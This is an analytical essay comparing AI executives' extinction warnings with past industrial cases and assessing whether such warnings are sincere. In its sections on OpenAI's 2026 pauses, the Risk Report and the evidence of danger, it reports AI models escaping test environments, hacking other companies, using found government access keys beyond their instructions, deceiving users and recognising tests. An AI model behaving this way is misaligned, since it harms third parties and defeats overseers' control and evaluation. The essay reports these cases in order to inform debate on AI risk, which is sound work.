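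## Earlier makers who faced the dangers of their own work

Like AI executives, scientists and companies in other fields have had to decide what to say about dangers they created, and whether to stop. But hardly anyone else has tried to sell a product while warning that it might kill everyone. The atomic scientists warned about what they had built, but they had no customers. Four cases from the 1970s onwards, involving genetic engineering, refrigerants, oil and cigarettes, show which parts of the AI executives' position are new.

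### The biologists' pause

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and two colleagues published a way of joining pieces of DNA and copying them inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Other biologists worried that a bacterium carrying the wrong genes might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already put off an experiment that would have placed DNA from a monkey tumour virus in a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut.

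Berg met a small group of scientists in April 1974, and that July he, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to pause some experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the technique, were among the 11 who signed, and the request applied to them too. It covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the pause.

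The biologists paused a few kinds of experiment for about seven months. The delay mattered to people racing to publish first, but no company lost sales because of it. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the techniques had no practical application yet. But Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the pause, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies.

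The pause ended in February 1975, when Berg and his fellow organisers gathered about 150 scientists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. Those would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The scientists advised against a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants, but private companies did not have to follow them.

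The organisers invited mostly scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists. Nobody represented laboratory technicians or the people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, so the people doing the research decided which of its dangers to discuss. Some neighbours later demanded a say, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents, including a nurse and a nun, questioned experts. The panel recommended allowing the work under slightly stricter rules than the federal ones.

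Asilomar counts against AI executives' claim that a collective halt could not work, because biologists in competing laboratories and different countries stopped without a treaty. But their pause was short and narrow, and most of them depended on public grants, so funders could easily punish anyone who cheated. AI companies have far more money at stake and no common funder. The biologists could also resume soon because they had thought of precautions that most of them trusted. The outbreaks they feared never came, and the National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules within a few years.

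### DuPont and the ozone layer

The American chemical company DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a profitable product used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

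In a newspaper advertisement in June 1975, DuPont promised to stop making the chemicals if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". Both statements appear in a Greenpeace (1997) paper attacking the company, but *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a more detached history, also describes the pledge and the resistance. It reports that DuPont helped pay for academic research into the theory while lobbying Congress to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans.

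Consumers did not wait for regulation, and large companies took CFCs out of their aerosols before federal agencies moved to phase out most of that use. American factories could now make more CFCs than customers wanted, and real prices did not rise for more than a decade. DuPont spent some $70 million looking for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). It found several candidates, but they cost more, and customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal and cheap. In the early 1980s, new scientific reports lowered the expected loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%, the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules, and DuPont stopped funding the search.

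In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. The following summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effects of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont supported a worldwide limit on emissions. It still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but accepted that scientists could not say how much growth would be safe. It added that substitutes could be on sale in about five years given the "necessary incentives".

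A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in production by 2000. In March 1988 an international panel, with McFarland as its only member from industry, found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

People still disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. Its executives said they had followed the science, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects of the 1988 decision in the week it was made. In later testimony, DuPont pointed to the National Medal of Technology it had received in 2002 for its leadership on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe think commercial interest mattered more. CFCs were no longer very profitable. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them, but customers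 would not pay those prices until governments restricted CFCs. According to Dialogue Earth, the head of DuPont's CFC division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market", presumably meaning pounds of chemicals.

Profit alone cannot explain when DuPont changed its position. The company had known about poor margins and possible substitutes since the late 1970s, but it resisted new limits until 1986. By then the ozone hole had alarmed the public, DuPont's own scientists had changed their assessment, and the company expected strict American rules that would not bind its foreign rivals. The executives may well have been sincere about the science, but having a new product to sell made the science much easier to accept. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves conclude that the treaty needed scientific evidence, political pressure and commercial incentives together.

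DuPont also gained less than it had hoped, which shows that a company that asks for regulation may not control what it gets. Electronics companies, which had been among its most profitable customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarcer CFCs and voted to phase out one of the main substitutes.

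### ExxonMobil's forecasts

The oil companies did almost the opposite. Scientists at Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, had been warning their executives about "potentially catastrophic" warming since at least 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists helped model 12 of these and took the others from outside researchers.

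Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if it matched the warming that followed to within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) did. Some of the 16 came from the same graph and differed only in how much carbon dioxide they assumed. If each graph or table is counted once, ten of 12 (83%) were accurate. When the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases, 75% were accurate by either count. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in independent studies.

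They also gave each projection a "skill score", on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming the temperature will not change. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67%, and the subset modelled by its own scientists averaged 72%. The forecasts Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

The company's leaders sounded much less certain in public. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, denied that there was "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". In 2005 he told a television interviewer that the climate varied naturally with sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes.

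Five of the 12 documents containing the forecasts were public scientific papers, and ExxonMobil rejects the charge that it misled the public. Two of the three researchers disclose that they had given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies. None of this changes how well the forecasts matched recorded temperatures, and it is hard to see how Raymond could dismiss prediction as impossible when his company had been predicting warming well for two decades.

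ExxonMobil played down the danger of its product, as one would expect a company to do. It is stranger for AI executives to warn that their products could cause extinction. In both industries, though, outsiders cannot easily compare what a company says with what it knows. Journalists obtained Exxon's internal memos only in 2015, almost 40 years after the first warnings.

### Philip Morris asks for regulation

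Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, fought regulation for years before asking to be regulated. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over tobacco, and Philip Morris and four other companies sued to stop it. The company admitted in 1999 that smoking causes cancer, according to the Corporate Research Project's *Altria and Philip Morris International*. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had overstepped its powers. Soon after the ruling, Philip Morris began saying that it wanted Congress to let the FDA regulate cigarettes.

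The company's reasons are unusually well documented, because a legal settlement in 1998 forced tobacco companies to release internal papers. McDaniel and Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, examined about 3,000 documents and concluded that the company mainly wanted to repair its image. In a poll the company commissioned in 2001, the share of adults who viewed it unfavourably fell from 50% to 35% once they learned that it supported FDA regulation. It also ran 12 focus groups to learn which explanations people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, so the company talked about stability and predictability. Executives told the board that regulation was probably inevitable and that the Republican Congress of the time would write milder rules than a Democratic one.

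Philip Morris wanted regulation on terms it could accept. It asked Congress not to let the FDA remove all the nicotine from cigarettes or make them taste unpleasant. It opposed picture warnings and wanted to go on describing some brands as "light". It also tried to hide how closely it was involved. A senior executive told *The Washington Post* in 2001 that the company had "significant problems" with one congressman's bill, but its public relations firm appears to have drafted talking points for the congressman to promote the bill.

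The bill that eventually passed in 2009 split the industry. Philip Morris, which had about half the American market, supported it, while R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, with about 38% between them, opposed it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* suggests that they feared for their market share, because tight limits on advertising make it hard for smaller brands to win customers from the leader. A Reynolds spokesman, quoted in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, called it "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades". Years earlier, a Philip Morris lawyer had told a member of Congress that it was "actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because the effort would then look less like a favour to tobacco.

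Leading health groups supported the bill too. A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded to Investor's Business Daily that it could strengthen Philip Morris, but thought the FDA needed the powers it granted. The bill was much tougher than the one Philip Morris had first wanted. It banned the word "light", required larger warnings and allowed the FDA to reduce nicotine, though not to zero, even if smokers disliked the result. But it exempted menthol from its ban on added flavours, which many saw as a concession to win the company's support. The rivals were probably right that the law favoured Philip Morris, but that didn't make it bad for public health.

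### What is new about the AI executives

The table compares the four cases with the AI leaders who have warned of extinction.

| Makers | Harm admitted or denied | Before or after the harm | Size of the harm claimed | Production | Rule sought | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biologists, 1974–75 | Admitted as a possibility | Before, and it never came | Disease outbreaks of unknown size | Some experiments paused, most later resumed | Laboratory precautions | Researchers, who largely wrote the rules |
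| DuPont, 1974–88 | Disputed, then admitted in stages | Backed limits after the ozone hole appeared | Ozone loss, with more skin cancer and crop damage | Continued, with a phase-out announced in 1988 | Worldwide limits on CFCs | The public and large chemical companies |
| ExxonMobil, 1977–2013 | Forecast by its scientists, doubted by its chief executives | Forecast before, doubted during | "Potentially catastrophic" warming, in internal warnings | Continued | Its chief executive argued against "drastic measures" in 2000; his successor endorsed a carbon tax in 2009 | Oil companies, from delay |
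| Philip Morris, 1999–2009 | Denied, then admitted | Long after | Cancer and other fatal disease in smokers | Continued | FDA regulation without a ban | Probably Philip Morris, and public health |
| AI executives, 2014–2026 | Admitted as a possibility | Before | Up to human extinction | Continued, with few interruptions | Disclosure laws, a regulator, limits on chip sales to China | Disputed |

People who make dangerous things have warned about them before. Berg and his colleagues warned about recombinant DNA within a year or so of its invention, and the atomic scientists had warned about their own work a generation earlier. Companies have also asked for rules from which they might profit. DuPont and Philip Morris both did, in alliance with campaigners who cared about the harm. These two cases are evidence against the claim that an AI company would ask for regulation only if it were sincere.

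AI company leaders warn of a greater danger than earlier makers did. DuPont's 1986 statement mentioned skin cancer and damage to crops and marine life, and even the atomic scientists of 1945 did not predict the end of humanity. Temperature records eventually showed that Exxon's scientists were right, and aircraft measurements over Antarctica did the same for Molina and Rowland. But nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction, so people have to judge it from smaller failures and from arguments.

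Early warnings from large companies are new, though scientists have given them before. DuPont and Philip Morris conceded the dangers of their products only after outside researchers had gathered a lot of evidence and regulators or courts were pressing them. Altman gave his warning before OpenAI existed, when no government was asking him to admit anything. An early warning also carries less legal risk than a late one, because there are no victims yet who could use it in court.

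The AI executives are most unusual in warning of human extinction while continuing to build at nearly full speed. The biologists paused until they had precautions they trusted, and DuPont set out to replace its product once it accepted the evidence. Philip Morris kept selling cigarettes after admitting that they kill, but it argued that informed adults were free to take the risk. AI executives cannot make that argument, since an AI that caused human extinction would also kill people who had never used it.

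## Can a warning from someone who profits be believed?

An AI executive who warns of extinction may gain or lose a fortune depending on how people react, and some listeners dismiss the warning for that reason alone. They may be treating three separate questions as one: whether the executive believes the warning, whether the executive has good evidence for it, and whether it is true.

Whether a speaker believes a warning is a separate question from whether it is true. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 believed in the danger and had sensible reasons to, but the outbreaks they feared never came. Lee Raymond of ExxonMobil publicly dismissed climate forecasting, though his own company had done it well. An AI executive might sincerely believe that AI threatens human extinction after years among colleagues who believe it, and still have little evidence. A government deciding what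 to do mainly needs to know whether the warning is true, though much of the public argument is about sincerity.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it, even insincerely. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a listener can still learn from cheap talk if the speaker wants a similar outcome, and can learn more the closer their interests are. A passenger who shouts that the bus is heading for a cliff is believable because the passenger is on the bus too. AI executives would also die in a human extinction, but they want investment, customers and favourable rules as well, and their listeners may not share those aims.

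A *costly signal* is an act that an insincere speaker would be much less likely to perform, because of the sacrifice it requires. The standard example comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can learn something about it from a degree if less able people find degrees harder to earn. If everybody found them equally hard to earn, employers would learn nothing about ability from a degree, however expensive it was. In the same way, a company's spending on safety is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have spent less.

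Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 100 company leaders sincerely believe AI could cause extinction and 50 do not. If 90% of the believers warn the public, and 60% of the others also warn because warnings attract attention, then 45 believers and 30 non-believers warn. A leader who warns therefore has a 60% chance (45 out of 75) of being sincere, only slightly higher than the 50% chance before the warning.

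Suppose a sincere leader has a 0.4 probability of doing something costly, such as withholding a profitable model, and an insincere leader has a 0.1 probability. Of the 45 sincere leaders who warned, 18 also do something costly, compared with 3 of the 30 insincere ones. A leader who has done both therefore has an 18 in 21 chance of being sincere, or about 86%. In odds, this is 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.1), or 6 to 1. Among leaders who warn but do nothing costly, 27 are sincere and 27 are not, so the odds return to even.

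Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among sincere leaders and among insincere ones, those who warn are as likely to perform the act as those who keep quiet. That could easily be false for insincere leaders, because those who warn may want a visible gesture to back up the warning. If 30% of the insincere leaders who warned performed the act, the final figure would be 67% instead of 86%.

The calculation also estimates only how likely it is that the leader believes the warning, so a figure of 86% has no bearing on how likely AI is to kill everyone.

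### Speaking against one's own interest

Psychologists have tested a related idea, that people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed participants a newspaper interview about the power of the courts. Some believed the speaker was a convicted criminal, and others believed he was a respected official. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger ones.

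Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied the reasoning behind this effect in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Participants read a politician's argument for protecting the environment against a polluting company. Beforehand, they learned something about his background or his audience that led them to expect either this position or the opposite one. He was more persuasive, and seemed less biased, when he took the side they didn't expect.

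Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two reasons for distrust. A speaker with a *reporting bias* knows the truth but has a motive to say something else. A speaker with a *knowledge bias* is honest but has a distorted view of the facts, perhaps because of the people around them. People who accuse AI executives of hype are alleging a reporting bias. But many of the executives have also spent years in a small community where talk of extinction is normal, and they hire from it. Making sacrifices can clear a speaker of reporting bias but not of knowledge bias, since people with a distorted view will make sacrifices for it too.

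These findings are hard to apply to extinction warnings, because listeners disagree about where an AI executive's interest lies. Stronger courts are clearly bad for a criminal, but a warning that AI could kill everyone might either hurt the company by frightening off customers and inviting regulation, or serve as marketing by making the product sound powerful. The effect of surprise presumably also fades. Musk's remark in 2014 was unexpected, but an audience in 2026 has heard such warnings for more than a decade. Altman's 2015 blog posts are better evidence of sincerity than anything he has said since, because he published them before he had an AI company to promote.

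### What OpenAI held back in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, along with four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. The pause applied to the newest models intended for release and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold afterwards, but smaller runs and product work continued.

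OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" but gave no total. Outside experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the hack alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. The new monitoring is more expensive. It adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it will not bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If OpenAI keeps paying for the monitoring after the publicity fades, that will be better evidence of sincerity than the two-week pause was.

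An executive who thought extinction was nonsense might also have paused after the Hugging Face hack, if only to avoid lawsuits and regulators. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the hack. The company had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches that level, and Forlini reports that it committed the company to pausing. OpenAI deserves limited credit for keeping that promise. It deserves some for the rating, because its own staff assess the models and a more cynical company could have found reasons to choose a lower level.

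The second pause followed a month later. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case they found keys that gave developers access to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, that hours later the company said it had stopped training its latest models. It promised to resume only when confident of "additional safeguards" and expected to need further pauses. The timing suggests that fear of bad press may have played a part, as well as the danger itself.

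On 28 September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, in the words of Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called this a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its instructions to finish a task.

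This decision is probably the best evidence of the three. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and found the problem in its own tests. But a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, and the announcement came the day before AI executives met President Trump to discuss safety. Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but objects that a private company should not make such decisions.

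In the worked example, a costly act was four times as likely from a sincere leader as from an insincere one. That ratio seems too high for OpenAI's acts in 2026, because each had an ordinary business reason. If sincere leaders were only twice as likely to act this way, the chance of sincerity would rise from 60% to 75%. All three acts also suggest that OpenAI worries about losing control of its models, which is less extreme than believing that AI could kill everyone.

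### Promises that the companies loosened

After the August pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had stopped building more capable models. Both had also made their written policies less restrictive.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, reports that the company said it would not do this lightly and would keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. The framework also lets OpenAI's leadership reject its internal safety group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees these decisions. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document.

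Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company introduced the policy in 2023, it said it would have to pause training if its models improved faster than it could put the required precautions in place. Version 3 drops the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company cannot show that the risk is acceptable. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, concludes that Anthropic is asking outsiders for trust, since it can rewrite the policy at any time.

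Anthropic has also had unintentional lapses. In August 2026 it disclosed that one of the automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that nobody had noticed for eleven months. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company then revised its earlier, more favourable assessment of that risk. The gap is stronger evidence about Anthropic's competence than about its sincerity, because an honest company can make such a mistake and Anthropic reported this one.

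Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode set out the case against Anthropic in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin implied that a company that feared this technology would not be doing everything it could to accelerate it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and accuses Anthropic's leaders of deception and of breaking the promise on which they founded the company.

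Amodei replied to Calvin publicly. He accepted that Anthropic had handled some things badly but called the chips and computing deals ordinary business. He defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed actions Anthropic had taken in the past year at a commercial cost. Mowshowitz, the blogger who mocked the 2025 Senate hearing, agrees that these actions were expensive but thinks other considerations compelled the company to act in several cases. The table lists some of the actions alongside reasons an insincere company might have had for taking them.

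| What Anthropic did | Cost to the company | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supported SB 53, California's AI disclosure law | Political risk, at a time when regulation was unpopular | A large company can comply more easily than a small one |
| Put strict filters on biological questions | Computing power and some frustrated customers | Avoiding blame for an attack |
| Delayed the general release of its Mythos model | Lost sales | Publicity for the model's abilities |
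| Clashed with the Department of War | Government business | Moral objections unrelated to extinction |
| Backed chip export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China | Lost sales | Holding back Chinese rivals |
| Gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | A large share of its value | Goodwill before selling shares to the public |

None of these alternative explanations proves bad faith, and Amodei noted that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. But they make each act weaker evidence than the size of the sacrifice suggests. The filters may be the most convincing item, because they cost money every day and annoy paying customers. They are evidence that Anthropic takes the threat of biological weapons seriously, but that concern only partly overlaps with the fear that AI itself will turn on people.

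The loosened promises are weak evidence of insincerity, because a leader who meant to keep them could also have good reason to loosen them. A leader who thinks a less careful rival would overtake any company that paused has good reason to remove a promise to pause alone. An outsider can still conclude that the policy will not reliably stop the company, whatever its leaders believe.

### What insiders say about private beliefs

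On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in a series of posts that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press "to sound sensible", but he had heard the same people express fear in private.

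If Coxon is right, the executives' public warnings understate what they believe, rather than exaggerating it as critics of hype suppose. Some public statements fit his account, such as Amodei's reference to "autonomy risks" and Altman's to "new risk areas".

Coxon's resignation was a costly signal. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he has left the industry. Giving up the money is evidence that he believes his warning, because money matters less to someone who expects the world to end soon. In the same way, a degree is evidence of ability because able people find it easier to earn.

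However, his sacrifice is evidence that he is sincere, not that the executives are. His account of their beliefs relies on conversations, and his posts did not name the people he had heard. Four months is also a short time to get to know a company's leaders, and people may talk more darkly among friends than when asked for a considered estimate. He was careful to limit his accusations, telling Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead but feared it would later.

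In a passage quoted by TheWrap, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. If he is right, asking whether "AI executives" are sincere is too crude, because the answer may vary from one company to the next.

Several people still working in the industry supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe and is "not clearly on track" to have one. This is close to a statement against interest,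 since it is hard to see how admitting that its own safety research is falling short would help Anthropic sell anything.

Other replies involved less sacrifice. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of human survival. He may well mean it, but he hasn't had to make that trade. The replies are also a skewed sample, because employees who thought Coxon was talking nonsense had little reason to say so while his posts were spreading. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was worried about the pace of development but said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was.

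The most relevant response came from Amodei, whom paddo (2026) quotes in *I Agree With Jacob* as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI. He could have dismissed Jacob, a junior employee of four months, and his agreement makes it harder to argue that the company's leaders privately regard warnings of extinction as a sales pitch.

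Private documents would be better evidence than anyone's recollection, as they were for Philip Morris, and a few exist for AI. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email from May 2015 in which Altman told him he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was almost certainly no, and that in that case it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He wasn't writing for the public, although he was trying to interest a wealthy man in a new project. The email suggests that his public and private views matched in 2015, but it is too old to show what he believes now.

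### Whether the companies have good evidence

A sincere executive can still be badly informed. The companies' best evidence of danger in 2026 was a series of incidents. Days after OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Some observers noted that people had switched off certain safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). These incidents are evidence that current models sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for, but it takes a further argument to show that a future model could overpower everyone.

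Measuring the risk is difficult even with full access to the models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that there is no settled way to find out whether a system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Coxon told Mills that models recognising when they are being tested was "just a daily fact" of his work.

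Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed attempts by a company to assess its own models. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low".

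METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

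The review was less independent than it might have been. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing, and the reviewers say the company's comments did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since promised evaluators more access. METR also saw extensive non-public data for a second review in November, on the risk of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

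A company can consistently rate the present risk as low while its chief executive warns of catastrophe. Hubinger said he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about a superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. A cynic could reply that this combination is also convenient, since warnings about the future attract attention and a low rating of present risk allows the company to keep selling. METR's criticism applies to both claims. If Anthropic's methods are too weak to rule out misalignment in current models, they are also a poor guide to how future models will behave.

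Outside experts cannot settle the matter either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to estimate the chance of various harms by late 2030. Over three rounds, the specialists saw one another's anonymous reasons. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as they were. "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, so an expensive enough cyberattack would qualify, and the figure is not an estimate of the risk of extinction.

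Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which subject experts gave a median estimate of about 3% for the chance that AI causes human extinction this century. The tournament's "superforecasters", people with good records of predicting ordinary events, gave a median of 0.38%. Hubinger's estimate is at least three times the experts' figure and covers a much shorter period, though he made it after several more years of rapid progress. The executives' fears therefore do not seem peculiar to people with shares to sell, but the estimates differ too widely for anyone to treat a particular figure as established.

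### Hypocrisy and trust

Many people find it suspicious that executives who warn that AI might kill everyone are also building it, but it is a fallacy to reject the warning for that reason. A doctor who smokes may be right that smoking causes cancer, and Amodei's job doesn't determine whether he is right about the danger of AI.

The doctor's smoking could still be evidence of what the doctor believes. A smoker may be addicted, but someone who really thought cigarettes were deadly would have a strong reason to stop. This inference is weaker for AI. Executives who think the danger is imaginary will build AI, but so will those who believe the warnings and accept the argument that a less careful company would build it anyway. Stanciuc therefore describes the situation as "not hypocrisy but a trap". That is fair to people who believe stopping would be useless, but too lenient if they have not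 tried hard to make a joint halt possible.

Hypocrisy can make people less willing to act on a warning, even if it is irrelevant to whether the warning is true. Having a large carbon footprint reduced climate researchers' credibility more than it reduced support for their policies. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, argues that people dislike hypocrites mainly because, by condemning a behaviour, they falsely imply that they do not do it themselves. The study's participants did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted to doing it. This may help the AI executives, who have never hidden that they are building the technology. But the hypocrites in the study had ordinary failings, and people may be less forgiving of someone who admits to endangering their lives.

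No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly compared people's trust in an extinction warning from an AI executive with their trust in the same warning from a scientist. General surveys suggest that people would trust the scientist more. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In an October 2024 Pew survey, 76% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. The questions are too different for the figures to be compared directly, and people who doubt that a company will behave responsibly might still believe it when it admits that its product is dangerous.

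Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people the same warning and randomly varying whether it came from a chief executive, an employee who had resigned or a university scientist, and whether the company had paused its work. Coxon's posts had 169 million views within days, which paddo puts at 28 times the figure for safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. But views measure attention, and some of those readers may have thought Coxon was wrong.

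## Do extinction warnings sell the product?

Frontier AI companies need enormous amounts of money, and their leaders' warnings might help raise it. A technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful, so warning of extinction also promotes the product. Nobody can sue over a disaster that hasn't happened, and talk of it takes up attention that reporters and legislators might otherwise give to harms the companies are already causing. Admitting the danger also makes the leaders look like responsible people. An executive who sincerely believes the warnings could still benefit in all these ways.

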